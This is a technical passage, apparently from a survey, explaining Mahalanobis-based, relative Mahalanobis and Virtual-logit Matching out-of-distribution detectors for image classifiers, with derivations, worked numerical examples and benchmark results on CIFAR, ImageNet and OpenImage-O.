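If the Mahalanobis score relies on information that classification ignores, it should combine well with a softmax-based detector such as ODIN. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, ODIN had an AUROC of 95.5%, the marginal score 97.7% and the combination 99.4%. The combination was less dependable when Kamoi and Kobayashi tuned it on adversarial examples instead of SVHN images. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, adding ODIN then cut the AUROC from 88.4% to 34.7%.

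They also offered an explanation for the input change, which a reviewer of the 2018 paper had found unexplained. A small step lowers the Mahalanobis score of both ID and OOD images, but it moved the features of SVHN images further. As the step size grew, the SVHN scores passed their minimum and rose steeply. At a step size of 0.01, the average CIFAR-10 score was still below its original value, while the average SVHN score was far above it. In this case, overshooting the minimum on OOD images raised the AUROC of the multi-layer detector from 98.37% to 99.14%. The step did not help on some other networks and datasets.

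### Why far-OOD features deviate in low-variance directions

Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, give a geometric explanation. They split the squared length of a feature's deviation from its class mean into shares p₁, p₂, …, one for each eigenvector of that class's covariance. The effective number of directions is then

1 / (p₁² + p₂² + …),

which equals m if the deviation is spread evenly over m directions. ID deviations stay mostly within the few directions where the class varies most. An unrelated image has no reason to deviate along those directions in particular, so its deviation spreads over many, and most of them have low variance.

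In their ImageNet experiments, the effective number was 35 for ID images, only 40 for SSB-hard (a near-OOD set), and 68 for textures (a far-OOD set). The difference was much larger when the ID images were skin lesions, with 8.5 for the lesions and 75.5 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

Another medical experiment supports the same conclusion, though the effect was modest. In *MaRS*, Di Salvo, Doerrich and Ledig (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct the features of tissue images. Its errors were larger on unrelated cell images than on ID images, and the ratio between the two was 1.64 times as high in the low-variance directions of the errors as in the high-variance ones.

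The pattern does not hold for every network. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025) recomputed detection results using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance eigenvectors. One vision transformer got its best FPR95 mainly from low-variance directions, while some other models came close to their best with a few high-variance directions.

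Kamoi and Kobayashi had already found exceptions among networks that learn to place examples of a class close together, rather than train through a softmax layer. They trained such networks on handwritten characters from many alphabets and used letters from another dataset as OOD inputs. The marginal Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 80.3% with one of these networks and 57.5% with another, while Euclidean distance reached 84.7% and 72.4%. With an ordinary classifier, the Mahalanobis distance did much better than Euclidean distance, with an AUROC of 80.7% compared to 47.5%.

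### CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10

Ren and colleagues studied a harder pair of datasets. They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and used CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The two datasets share no classes, but some of their classes are similar, such as the pickup trucks in CIFAR-100 and the larger trucks in CIFAR-10. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for maximum softmax probability.

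They plotted each eigenvector's average contribution to the score. The average was clearly higher for OOD images than for ID images in the 120 directions with the most variance, and about the same in the rest. They also computed partial distances on this pair. When they used only the top directions, the AUROC rose to 79.7% with 76 directions, then declined as they added more. When they used only the bottom directions, it fell as they excluded more of the top ones, the reverse of what Kamoi and Kobayashi had found with SVHN.

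Directions without signal harm detection by adding noise. If the features are Gaussian, each direction contributes a random amount with mean 1 and variance 2 to the squared distance. The sum of 500 such contributions has a standard deviation of about 32, which can hide a sizeable difference in the other directions.

Ren and colleagues illustrated this with simulated data in 1,024 dimensions. Two ID classes had means at −1 and 1 along the first dimension, with a standard deviation of 0.25 in every dimension. OOD points followed the same distribution, except that their means were at −3 and 3. An OOD point is typically eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean along the first dimension, so that dimension alone would separate the points almost perfectly. But this distance adds only 64 to the score. ID scores average 1,024 with a standard deviation of 45, and OOD scores average 1,088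 with a standard deviation of 48, so the two overlap heavily. These figures imply an AUROC of about 83%, and the simulation gave 83.1%.

The findings on SVHN and CIFAR-10 are therefore compatible. Low-variance directions help detect OOD inputs that deviate along them, as house numbers do, but only add noise when OOD inputs have typical values in those directions, as photographs of similar objects tend to.

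The number of classes also seems to matter. With CIFAR-100 as the in-distribution dataset and CIFAR-10 as the out-of-distribution one, the marginal distance, which ignores the labels, had an AUROC of 52.9%, 22 points below the class-based score. With the datasets swapped, the marginal distance had 83.8% and the class-based score 88.5%, a gap of less than 5 points. A hundred class means can span 99 dimensions, while ten can span only 9, so the labels affect a much larger part of the distance on CIFAR-100.

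### The relative Mahalanobis score

Ren and colleagues proposed to subtract the marginal distance from the class distance. Their relative Mahalanobis score (RMD) is

RMD(z) = minₖ MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z).

The relative Mahalanobis distance compares how well a feature fits its best class with how well it fits the training data as a whole. The idea came from earlier work on generative models, where an input's raw density could be a poor OOD score and dividing it by the density under a background model worked better.

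RMD is a likelihood ratio of this kind. Let pₖ be the Gaussian density of class k and p₀ the density of the single Gaussian fitted to all the features. In d dimensions,

log pₖ(z) = −½MDₖ(z) − ½ log det Σ − (d/2) log 2π,

log p₀(z) = −½MD₀(z) − ½ log det Σ₀ − (d/2) log 2π.

Subtracting the second line from the first and multiplying by −2 gives

MDₖ(z) − MD₀(z) = −2 log(pₖ(z)/p₀(z)) + log(det Σ₀/det Σ).

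The last term is the same for every class and every input, so it does not affect the ranking. A high RMD therefore means that no class Gaussian fits the feature much better than the background Gaussian does.

To see what the subtraction changes, suppose two equally common classes have means at (−5, 0) and (5, 0), with Σ = diag(4, 0.04). The spread of the class means adds 5² = 25 to the variance along the horizontal axis and nothing along the vertical axis, so Σ₀ = diag(29, 0.04).

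| Feature | MD | MD₀ | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), halfway between the classes | 6.25 | 0 | 6.25 |
| (5, 0.6), slightly above a class mean | 9 | 9.86 | −0.86 |
| (5, 3), far above a class mean | 225 | 225.86 | −0.86 |

Suppose the midpoint belongs to a new class that resembles both known ones, and (5, 0.6) is an ID input with an unusually large vertical deviation. The Mahalanobis score ranks the ID input as more atypical because 0.6 is three standard deviations vertically. In RMD the vertical terms cancel, so the ID input scores 0 − 25/29 = −0.86 and the midpoint correctly gets the higher score. Such a large deviation is rare along a single axis, but random fluctuations along hundreds of low-variance directions can easily add up and cause the same error.

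The third point lies 15 standard deviations from the nearest class, yet it has exactly the same RMD as the second. RMD cannot detect a deviation, however large, along a direction in which the classes do not differ.

This cancellation is exact in any number of dimensions. In the whitened coordinates introduced above, the term r drops out:

RMD(z) = minₖ |u − mₖ|² − uᵀ(I+B)⁻¹u.

With K classes, u has at most K−1 dimensions, so RMD uses at most 9 numbers for CIFAR-10 and 99 for CIFAR-100, and discards the rest of the feature. The limit of 99 is close to the 120 directions where Ren and colleagues saw a signal, although the top eigenvectors of Σ do not necessarily span the same subspace as the class means.

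The differences between the logits of the 2018 Gaussian classifier depend on the same numbers, so RMD uses no information that this classifier's softmax probabilities lack, but it uses that information differently. In the earlier one-dimensional example, with class means at −1 and 1 and a variance of 1, the softmax gave one class a probability above 99.999% at z = 10. RMD is −0.5 at a class mean, 1 at the midpoint and 81 − 100/2 = 31 at z = 10. It can still flag features far outside all classes if they depart in a direction that separates the classes.

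### Results with and without pretraining

Ren and colleagues tested RMD on images, text and DNA. In the DNA task, a classifier sorts sequences of 250 letters into ten classes of bacteria, and the OOD sequences come from 60 other classes. They pre-trained BERT, a language-model architecture, on DNA sequences for this task. The table gives AUROCs for some of their experiments. It omits maximum softmax probability where the network had no trained classifier.

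| Network | ID against OOD data | Maximum softmax probability | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 80.1% | 74.9% | 81.0% |
| Wide ResNet, no pretraining | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 89.3% | 88.5% | 89.7% |
| Convolutional network, no pretraining | DNA | 66.5% | 53.1% | 69.0% |
| Vision transformer, pre-trained only | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | – | 67.2% | 79.9% |
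| BERT, pre-trained only | DNA | – | 48.5% | 60.4% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10 | 92.3% | 94.4% | 93.1% |
| Vision transformer, fine-tuned | CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 99.9% | 98.8% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | DNA | 72.0% | 55.9% | 72.0% |

RMD outperformed the plain Mahalanobis score on networks without pretraining and on pretrained networks that had not been fine-tuned. On the networks without pretraining, it beat maximum softmax probability by at most 2.5 points. On the fine-tuned vision transformer, RMD was about one point worse than the plain score. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes most features that do not help to separate classes, which leaves little for RMD to cancel. On the DNA task, however, RMD kept a 16-point lead after fine-tuning.

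On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the paper lists the same AUROCs for BiT before and after fine-tuning (81.37% for the plain score and 84.60% for RMD). One of the entries is probably a copying error, so they are weak evidence about the effect of fine-tuning. With the datasets swapped, RMD had its largest lead over maximum softmax probability on the fine-tuned BiT (94.9% against 85.7%), but the plain score reached 94.6%.

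RMD does not depend on Gaussian densities. Ren and colleagues also fitted normalizing flows, which are neural networks that model more complicated distributions, to the features of the Wide ResNet. On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, the class-specific density alone had an AUROC of 76.1%, and dividing it by the background density raised this to 78.3%. The gain was smaller than with Gaussian densities, whose ratio reached 81.0%.

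### The fall of the Mahalanobis score during training

On the DNA task, the Mahalanobis score became a worse detector as the classifier's accuracy rose. After 50,000 training steps, the convolutional network classified 82.2% of test sequences correctly, and the score's AUROC was 66.2%. By step 500,000, test accuracy had risen to 85.7% and training accuracy to almost 100%, but the AUROC had dropped to 53.1%, close to chance. RMD improved with accuracy and then levelled off.

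BERT showed the same decline during fine-tuning. Its Mahalanobis AUROC peaked early at 77.5%, above RMD's final 72.0%, but ended at 55.9%. A user would need OOD examples to know when to stop, and stopping at the peak would also have given a less accurate classifier. Ren and colleagues did not establish why the score declines.

### Similar classes and distant inputs in independent tests

In *OpenOOD v1.5*, Zhang and colleagues compared both scores on near and far OOD data. The table gives average AUROCs for a ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets and a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

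| ID data | OOD group | Maximum softmax probability | MD | RMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0% | 84.2% | 89.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7% | 89.7% | 92.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3% | 58.7% | 80.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8% | 69.4% | 82.9% |
| ImageNet | Near | 76.0% | 55.4% | 77.0% |
| ImageNet | Far | 85.2% | 74.3% | 86.4% |

RMD beat the plain score on far OOD as well as near OOD, so on these networks the directions it discards must have added more noise than signal even for textures and digits. On near OOD, however, RMD mostly just matched maximum softmax probability. Its gains over the plain score also depend on the network, and they nearly vanish on a vision transformer trained on ImageNet.

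Near OOD remains hard to detect because images from similar classes can look ordinary even in the directions that separate the known classes. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, report that near-OOD images activate the feature directions typical of their predicted class about as strongly as ID images do, whereas far-OOD images mostly do not. They therefore measured deviations within 16 such directions for each class, using the class's own covariance. Adding this signal to a Mahalanobis score on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet raised the near-OOD AUROC from 74.7% to 78.2%. With a tied covariance in the same directions, the AUROC reached only 74.8%, so nearly all of the gain on this network depended on using a separate covariance for each class.

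A detector can also keep the directions that RMD cancels without letting them outweigh the others. *WDiscOOD* (2023) whitens the features and splits them into a subspace that separates the classes and a residual subspace in which all classes gather around one centre. It computes a separate score in each. In the two-dimensional example, the horizontal axis is the first subspace and the vertical axis the second, so the second score would detect the point (5, 3). Virtual-logit Matching also uses low-variance directions, by combining the length of a feature's residual with the logits.

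## 2022: Virtual-logit Matching

Virtual-logit Matching (ViM) adds an artificial "out of distribution" class to a trained classifier. The logit of this class grows with the size of the part of an input's feature vector that lies outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. Wang and colleagues designed ViM to combine information from the logits and the features, which most earlier detectors had used separately. The logits show how strongly an input resembles each known class, but the features can be unusual in ways that the logits do not reflect.

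### Directions that cannot change the logits

In matrix form, the final layer computes the logits as ℓ = Wᵀz + b, where the columns of W are the class weights wₖ and b lists the constants bₖ. The changes to z that leave every logit unchanged form the null space of Wᵀ, the set of vectors n for which Wᵀn = 0. With N features and C classes, this space has at least N − C dimensions. BiT, the network in Wang and colleagues' main experiments, has 2,048 features and 1,000 classes, so its null space has at least 1,048 dimensions.

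In *Outlier Detection through Null Space Analysis of Neural Networks*, Cook, Zare and Gader (2020) added heavy noise to an image without changing a network's output. Their detector, NuSA, divides the length of the part of a feature outside the null space by the length of the whole feature. They built this ratio into the training of a small network, which then detected unfamiliar CIFAR-10 classes better than some dedicated outlier detectors but worse than a nearest-neighbour method.

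Wang and colleagues computed the same ratio on an already trained BiT. Its AUROC was 95.5% with photographs of textures as the OOD data. Among scores that used only logits or probabilities, the best was KL Matching, at 86.9%. It compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each class.

The null space depends only on the final layer's weights, so it does not show which deviations are unusual. If training features vary widely along a direction in the null space, a large deviation there is normal, so Wang and colleagues divided the feature space according to the training features instead.

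### The principal space and the residual

ViM first moves the origin of the feature space to

o = −(Wᵀ)⁺b,

where (Wᵀ)⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of Wᵀ. If there are at least as many features as classes and the class weights are linearly independent, then Wᵀo = −b. The logits become ℓ = Wᵀ(z − o), without constants, and they are all zero at o. Many points may have this property, and the pseudo-inverse picks the one closest to the old origin.

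A vision transformer with 768 features and 1,000 classes generally has no point in feature space where all logits are zero, so o is the point where the sum of squared logits is smallest. ViM still uses the classifier's original logits, so this approximation affects only the residual.

The next step finds the directions in which the training features mostly lie. Let X be the matrix whose rows are the shifted training features zᵢ − o. The eigenvectors of XᵀX with the D largest eigenvalues span the principal space. This is close to an ordinary principal component analysis, except that the centre is o instead of the mean feature μ₀. If Σ₀ is the covariance around μ₀ and n is the number of training features, then

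XᵀX / n = Σ₀ + (μ₀ − o)(μ₀ − o)ᵀ.

The principal space therefore tends to include the direction from o to the mean feature, as well as the directions of greatest spread.

The residual is the part of z − o that lies outside the principal space. Let v₁, …, v_N be the eigenvectors, each of length one and sorted by eigenvalue, and let aᵢ = vᵢ·(z − o). The length ρ of the residual is given by

ρ(z)² = sum of aᵢ² over i = D+1, …, N.

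Wang and colleagues also tested ρ alone as a detector. On the textures it had an AUROC of 97.7%, compared with 95.5% for the null-space ratio.

Finding the principal space requires a sample of training features, which someone who downloads a trained network may not have. *Frustratingly Easy Feature Reconstruction for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) avoids this requirement by using a subspace defined by the classifier itself.

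### From residual to virtual logit

The residual length cannot serve as a logit directly, because the softmax is very sensitive to scale. If the largest logits are around 10 and the residual lengths around 0.1, the added class will get a probability near zero for almost every input. ViM therefore multiplies the length by a constant,

α = (mean of the largest logit) / (mean of ρ),

where both means run over a sample of training images. Wang and colleagues used 200,000 images. The virtual logit αρ then has the same average as the largest real logit.

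The ViM score is the softmax probability of the added class:

ViM(z) = exp(αρ) / (exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_C) + exp(αρ)).

A simpler expression gives the same ranking. If S = exp(ℓ₁) + … + exp(ℓ_C), then the odds of the added class are

ViM / (1 − ViM) = exp(αρ) / S.

Taking logarithms gives

log(ViM / (1 − ViM)) = αρ − log S = αρ + E,

where E = −log S is the energy score. The logarithm of the odds always rises with the probability, so αρ + E has exactly the same AUROC and FPR95 as the ViM score. In other words, ViM is the energy score plus a multiple of the residual length.

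If a two-class classifier's training images have an average largest logit of 6 and an average residual length of 0.5, then α = 12. The table compares three inputs to this classifier.

| Logits | Residual length | Maximum softmax probability | Energy | αρ + E | ViM score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (6, 1) | 0.5 | 99.3% | −6.01 | −0.01 | 0.50 |
| (6, 1) | 1.0 | 99.3% | −6.01 | 5.99 | 0.998 |
| (3, 1) | 0.5 | 88.1% | −3.13 | 2.87 | 0.95 |

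The first input is typical of the training data. The second has the same logits, so energy and maximum softmax probability cannot distinguish it from the first. However, its residual is twice as long, and its ViM score is close to 1. The third has an ordinary residual but low logits, which also raise the score.

A ViM score of around 0.50 is normal for a training image because of how α is chosen. The quantity log S is at least as large as the largest logit and exceeds it by at most ln C. Since αρ has the same average as the largest logit over the sample used to set α, αρ + E must average between −ln C and 0 over that sample. For a confident classifier, this average is near 0, which corresponds to a probability of about one half. As with the Mahalanobis score, the user has to set the threshold from ID scores.

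The formula also connects ViM to the Gaussian model of 2018. In that model, the improbability of a feature is the energy plus the quadratic term ½zᵀΣ⁻¹z, up to a constant. ViM replaces the quadratic term with αρ, which grows linearly with deviations outside the principal space and is unaffected by deviations inside it. If a feature moves far out within the principal space in a direction that raises one logit, its energy falls and its residual stays the same, so ViM ranks it as more and more typical, as the energy score does.

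### The residual and the Mahalanobis distance

The residual resembles the partial Mahalanobis distance that Kamoi and Kobayashi computed from low-variance components. But the residual measures deviations from o instead of from a class mean or the overall mean, and it weights them all equally instead of dividing by the variances.

ViM loses little by leaving out the class means if they lie almost entirely inside the principal space. This is plausible for BiT, for which Wang and colleagues set D to 1,000, the number of classes. But the residual then contains almost no information about which class an input resembles, so ViM has to get that information from the logits.

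The residual length weights all directions equally, so it can understate how unusual a deviation is. Suppose the residual space has two directions, in which the training features have means of zero and standard deviations of 0.5 and 0.05. A deviation of 0.5 gives the same residual length in either direction, but it is one standard deviation in the first and ten in the second, so the squared Mahalanobis distances are 1 and 100. But equal weights avoid dividing by tiny variances that may be badly estimated. The residual also gives full weight to directions in which the training features do not vary at all, whereas a Mahalanobis distance with a pseudo-inverse ignores them.

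Di Salvo and colleagues compared equal weighting with Mahalanobis weighting on medical images, using the errors of a small network trained to reconstruct features. The plain length of the errors had an average AUROC of 81.6% over five tests, and the Mahalanobis distance on the same errors had 86.0%. A linear residual with equal weights, the kind ViM uses, reached 85.0%, only one percentage point below the Mahalanobis distance.

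### OpenImage-O and the other test sets

Wang and colleagues also built a new OOD test set for ImageNet classifiers because they considered the existing ones too noisy or too narrow. Some earlier sets relied on the labels of entire categories, which can overlap with ImageNet classes. For instance, the category "bubbly" in a standard texture collection overlaps with the ImageNet class "bubble".

The new set, OpenImage-O, contains 17,632 images. Wang and colleagues drew it from the test set of OpenImages, which has 125,436 photographs collected from Flickr without a fixed list of class names. They used an ImageNet classifier to find the ten most likely classes for each photograph. Human labelers saw the names of these classes, along with the most similar ImageNet picture from each, and decided whether the photograph belonged to any of them. They could also mark it as difficult. At least two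 people labeled each photograph independently, and the new set includes only those they agreed were OOD.

This procedure misses an ImageNet object if its class is not among the ten proposals. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several OOD test sets. Leaving out unclear cases, they found ImageNet objects in every set, including four that Wang and colleagues used.

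| OOD test set | Content | Images showing an ImageNet class |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | Varied photographs from Flickr | 4.9% |
| Textures | Surfaces and patterns, without four overlapping categories | 20.0% |
| iNaturalist | Plants | 2.5% |
| ImageNet-O | Pictures selected to fool a classifier | 20.2% |

ImageNet-O consists of images chosen because a ResNet-50 assigned them a known class with high confidence, so scores based on softmax probabilities tend to do badly on it by design.

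Wang and colleagues argue that a narrow test set is easy to "hack", meaning that a detector can do well on it by exploiting one peculiarity. They measured this roughly by the gap between the best AUROC and the average over nine detectors on BiT. The gap was 5.6 points on OpenImage-O, 6.1 on iNaturalist, 10.5 on the textures and 14.4 on ImageNet-O. It depends on the choice of detectors as well as on the test set.

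### Results on BiT

The BiT model in these experiments was trained only on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. All the detectors in the table are post-hoc, and the figures are AUROCs.

| Detector | OpenImage-O | Textures | iNaturalist | ImageNet-O | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.2% | 79.8% | 87.9% | 57.1% | 77.3% |
| Energy | 84.8% | 81.1% | 84.5% | 63.6% | 78.5% |
| KL Matching | 89.0% | 86.9% | 93.0% | 65.7% | 83.6% |
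| Residual alone | 80.6% | 97.7% | 76.8% | 81.6% | 84.1% |
| Mahalanobis | 83.1% | 97.3% | 85.7% | 80.4% | 86.6% |
| ViM | 91.5% | 98.9% | 89.3% | 83.9% | 90.9% |

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, ViM had a higher AUROC than both of its components on every test set. On OpenImage-O, it reached 91.5%, compared with 80.6% for the residual and 84.8% for energy. The two components must therefore have detected partly different images. ViM also had a lower average FPR95 than the Mahalanobis score, at 41.5% compared with 53.3%.

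ViM never beat its best rival by more than 2.6 points on any single test set. Its average score was 4.3 points ahead mainly because each rival did badly on at least one set. The logit-based scores failed on ImageNet-O, and the residual and the Mahalanobis score were weak on photographs of plants and varied scenes. ViM's consistency is useful because users seldom know which kind of OOD input they will meet.

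The contamination that Bitterwolf and colleagues found changes how to interpret the texture result. ViM's FPR95 on the textures was 4.7%, so it flagged about 95% of the images. If 20% of the images show an ImageNet class, ViM must have flagged at least three quarters of those, compared with 5% of ordinary ImageNet images. If any image of a known class counts as ID, ViM was wrong to flag those texture images. These mistakes suggest that it responded partly to how unusual the images look, for example because they are close-ups of patterns, and not only to unfamiliar content.

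### Results on other networks

Wang and colleagues repeated the tests on five more networks: two convolutional networks (RepVGG and ResNet-50d) and three transformers (ViT, Swin and DeiT). The table gives the average AUROC over the four test sets, with the average FPR95 in brackets.

| Network | Energy | Residual alone | Mahalanobis | ViM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiT | 78.5% (79.7%) | 84.1% (56.2%) | 86.6% (53.3%) | 90.9% (41.5%) |
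| ViT | 94.9% (22.4%) | 92.9% (30.2%) | 96.0% (19.5%) | 96.2% (18.1%) |
| RepVGG | 76.4% (79.0%) | 84.2% (59.0%) | 86.1% (59.4%) | 87.8% (50.5%) |
| ResNet-50d | 71.1% (78.4%) | 87.0% (58.6%) | 88.3% (55.7%) | 89.2% (52.6%) |
| Swin | 87.8% (35.1%) | 92.9% (37.4%) | 92.2% (40.4%) | 94.1% (31.0%) |
| DeiT | 72.8% (70.1%) | 84.2% (74.1%) | 85.0% (73.2%) | 85.3% (70.0%) |

ViM had the highest average AUROC on all six networks. It led the Mahalanobis score by 0.2 to 2.0 points on five of them and by much more on BiT. On ViT, the Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC on two of the four test sets, with 99.5% against 99.4% on iNaturalist and 92.8% against 92.6% on ImageNet-O.

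ViM's weakest result was with DeiT, where its average FPR95 was 70.0%, compared with 66.4% for maximum softmax probability and 63.9% for ODIN. The supplement by Wang and colleagues lists an AUROC of 95.3% for ViM with DeiT on ImageNet-O, which would be far above every other detector. This is almost certainly a misprint, because the stated average implies 75.3%, just below the Mahalanobis score's 76.0%.

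The high scores on ViT owe much to its pretraining on ImageNet-21K, which covers many more classes than the 1,000 in the ID data. The images in ImageNet-O come from ImageNet-21K, so the network may have trained on the same images that the detectors were supposed to flag. ViM did worse with ViT than with BiT only on the textures (95.3% against 98.9%). Wang and colleagues suspect that ViT responds strongly to small patches, which in a texture can match those of a known object even when the object is absent.

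ViM's success on ViT may not depend on recovering information that the final layer discards. ViT has 768 features and 1,000 classes, so if its class weights span the whole feature space, any change in the features changes at least one logit, and the final layer discards nothing. Adding the residual to the energy score still raised the average AUROC from 94.9% to 96.2%, probably because the energy score reduces the 1,000 logits to a single number. The residual can add information that this number lacks, even if the logits contain it.

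Later comparisons covered many more networks. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested 44 ImageNet models and found an average FPR95 of 41.9% for ViM, against 34.9% for a Mahalanobis score on features scaled to length one.

Wang and colleagues also present speed as an advantage of ViM. After feature extraction, ViM scored all of OpenImage-O in 1.5 seconds, while their Mahalanobis implementation took 2,135 seconds. As with the timings in *MOS*, most of this gap must come from the implementation, because on BiT an efficient Mahalanobis score needs only about three times as many multiplications as the residual.

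### Choosing D and α

The dimension D determines which deviations count as unusual. If D is too small, the residual includes directions in which ordinary training images differ from one another, which adds noise. If D is too large, few directions remain in which an OOD feature can stand out.

Wang and colleagues suggest setting D to the number of classes. When a network has fewer features than classes, this is impossible, and they recommend a value between one third and two thirds of the number of features. In their experiments they used D = 1,000 for networks with more than 1,500 features and D = 512 for the others. On BiT and ViT, performance changed little over a wide range of values of D.

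The constant α sets the balance between the two terms. As α approaches zero, the ranking approaches that of the energy score, and as α grows large, it approaches that of the residual. Wang and colleagues multiplied their α by various factors and found that the original value worked best overall on both BiT and ViT. Other values improved the results on some test sets, but it was hard to improve all of them at once.

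The formula for α gives the virtual logit the same average as the largest real logit, but it does not equalise how much the two vary, and only variation affects the ranking of inputs. If αρ stays within 5% of its average for nearly all inputs while the energy varies by 30%, the energy will largely determine the ranking. Matching the averages therefore does not guarantee good performance, and the evidence that the formula works well on ImageNet networks is experimental.

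The combination can also do much worse than the residual alone. In the medical tests by Di Salvo and colleagues, a linear residual averaged an AUROC of 85.0%, while ViM averaged 57.4%. They kept a general-purpose vision transformer unchanged and trained only a new final layer for the medical classes. Maximum softmax probability averaged 55.8%, barely above chance, so the logits contained little useful information. Adding them to the residual probably masked the residual's signal.

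### OOD inputs with small residuals

With BiT, ViM came only third on the iNaturalist plants. Its AUROC was 89.3%, compared with 93.0% for KL Matching and 91.5% for ReAct, which caps unusually large feature values before computing the energy. ViM trailed KL Matching by more in FPR95, with 55.7% against 33.3%.

Wang and colleagues connect this to the size of the residuals. The table lists the average residual length on BiT and the AUROC of the residual alone.

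| OOD test set | Average residual length | AUROC of the residual |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 4.65 | 76.8% |
| OpenImage-O | 5.04 | 80.6% |
| ImageNet-O | 5.16 | 81.6% |
| Textures | 8.16 | 97.7% |

The two columns rise together, as expected for a score that consists only of the residual length. ViM uses αρ + E, so if OOD inputs have the same distribution of residual lengths as ID inputs, the first term doesn't help separate them and detection relies on the energy. The plants were a less extreme case, since the residual still had an AUROC well above 50% and ViM beat the energy score by 4.8 points.

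The residual does not reflect which class an input resembles, and Wang and colleagues argue that this information matters for the plants because they differ only subtly from one another. Their comparison with MOS fits this explanation. MOS, Huang and Li's detector, fine-tunes the network with its classes sorted into groups. It reached an AUROC of 98.2% on the plants but was behind ViM on the other three sets, with 60.6% on ImageNet-O. When Wang and colleagues added the same groups to ViM without fine-tuning, its AUROC on the plants rose by less than one point.

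The problem with plants also depends on the network. With RepVGG, Swin and DeiT, ViM had the highest AUROC of all nine detectors on iNaturalist. Wang and colleagues list this dependence as a second limitation, because a method that changes no weights cannot improve poor features. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) go further in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, arguing that no combination of features and logits overcomes this basic limitation.

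### Features close to the new origin

The formula has another consequence, which concerns features close to o. Suppose that o makes all logits exactly zero. At o the residual is also zero, so

αρ + E = 0 − log(1 + 1 + … + 1) = −ln C.

The average score of the training images lies between −ln C and 0, and it equals −ln C only if every image has identical logits for all classes. A feature at o scores −ln C, which is below the training average for any useful classifier. With 1,000 classes, −ln C is about −6.9, which corresponds to a ViM score of 1/1,001.

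An OOD feature can also become more "typical" by moving towards o. The logits and the residual length are both proportional to the distance from o, so they shrink by the same factor. For example, suppose an OOD image has a virtual logit of 16, one logit of 8 and 999 logits of 0.

| Distance from o | Largest logit | Virtual logit | αρ + E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 16 | 7.7 |
| Half | 4 | 8 | 1.0 |
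| A quarter | 2 | 4 | −2.9 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −6.9 |

An ordinary ID image with one logit of 12, 999 logits of 0 and a virtual logit of 12 scores about −0.01. The OOD image scores much higher at its original distance, but at a quarter of that distance it already scores as more typical than the ID image. As the logits shrink, the energy rises to at most −ln C in this example, while the virtual logit falls to zero.

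A nearly blank image might therefore pass as ID if the network responds to it weakly. Müller and Hein report that images of a single colour often produce short feature vectors. If the constants in the final layer are small, o lies near the zero vector, so these short vectors are close to o. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that ViM accepted every black, white and grey test image on two ConvNeXt networks. This is consistent with the formula, although they did not measure how far the features were from o.

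## From 2022: Familiar classes in changed conditions

A detector that measures how unusual an image's features are can flag a familiar object because the photograph is blurred, foggy or from a new camera. Yang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this is a mistake, and they built benchmarks that count it as one. Other researchers want these images flagged, because classifiers are often less accurate in changed conditions. On ImageNet, the Mahalanobis score, RMD and ViM all do little better than chance at telling new classes from familiar classes seen in changed conditions.

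### Why blur or fog raises the scores

Suppose that a change in conditions adds the same vector δ to every ID feature. If the features had mean μ and covariance Σ before the change, their average squared Mahalanobis distance from μ rises from d, the number of dimensions, to

d + δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The added term is the squared Mahalanobis length of the shift, so it depends on the shift's direction as well as its size.

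In the two-dimensional cloud with Σ = diag(4, 0.04), the average squared distance is 2. A shift of 0.4 along the vertical, low-variance axis adds 0.16/0.04 = 4 and raises the average to 6. The same shift along the horizontal axis adds only 0.16/4 = 0.04, for an average of 2.04. If the cloud is Gaussian, 95% of the unshifted points fall below a threshold of 5.99. After the vertical shift, 42% of the points exceed it, compared with 5.3% after the horizontal shift.

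Small shifts add up over many dimensions. With 512 independent Gaussian dimensions and a shift of half a standard deviation in each, the average squared Mahalanobis distance rises from 512 to 640. A threshold set for a 5% false-alarm rate on unshifted data would be about 566, and the shift would raise that rate to about 97%.

A change in conditions can also widen the cloud without moving its centre. If camera noise adds a variance of 0.04 in both directions of the two-dimensional example, the average distance rises from 2 to 3.01, and almost all of the increase comes from the vertical axis.

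ViM's residual grows in the same way. Suppose the horizontal axis is the principal space and the vertical coordinate averages zero. The mean squared residual is 0.04. The vertical shift raises it to 0.20, while the horizontal shift leaves it unchanged. A threshold on the residual length that accepts 95% of the unshifted points would flag 52% of the vertically shifted ones. If the change in conditions also lowers the logits, the energy rises, so both terms of the ViM score increase.

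RMD is unaffected by shifts along directions in which the classes do not differ, so it should avoid some of these false alarms. But blur can also remove details that distinguish the classes, and RMD is sensitive to shifts along the directions that separate them.

A user with ID data from the new conditions could raise the threshold from 5.99 to 14.6, which would bring the false-alarm rate after the vertical shift back to 5%. The detector would then accept any feature within 3.8 standard deviations of the old mean, instead of 2.4, so it would miss more new classes.

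*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) found that every detector it tested reacted to ImageNet-C, a collection of ImageNet photographs with added noise, blur and other corruption.

### Full-spectrum benchmarks

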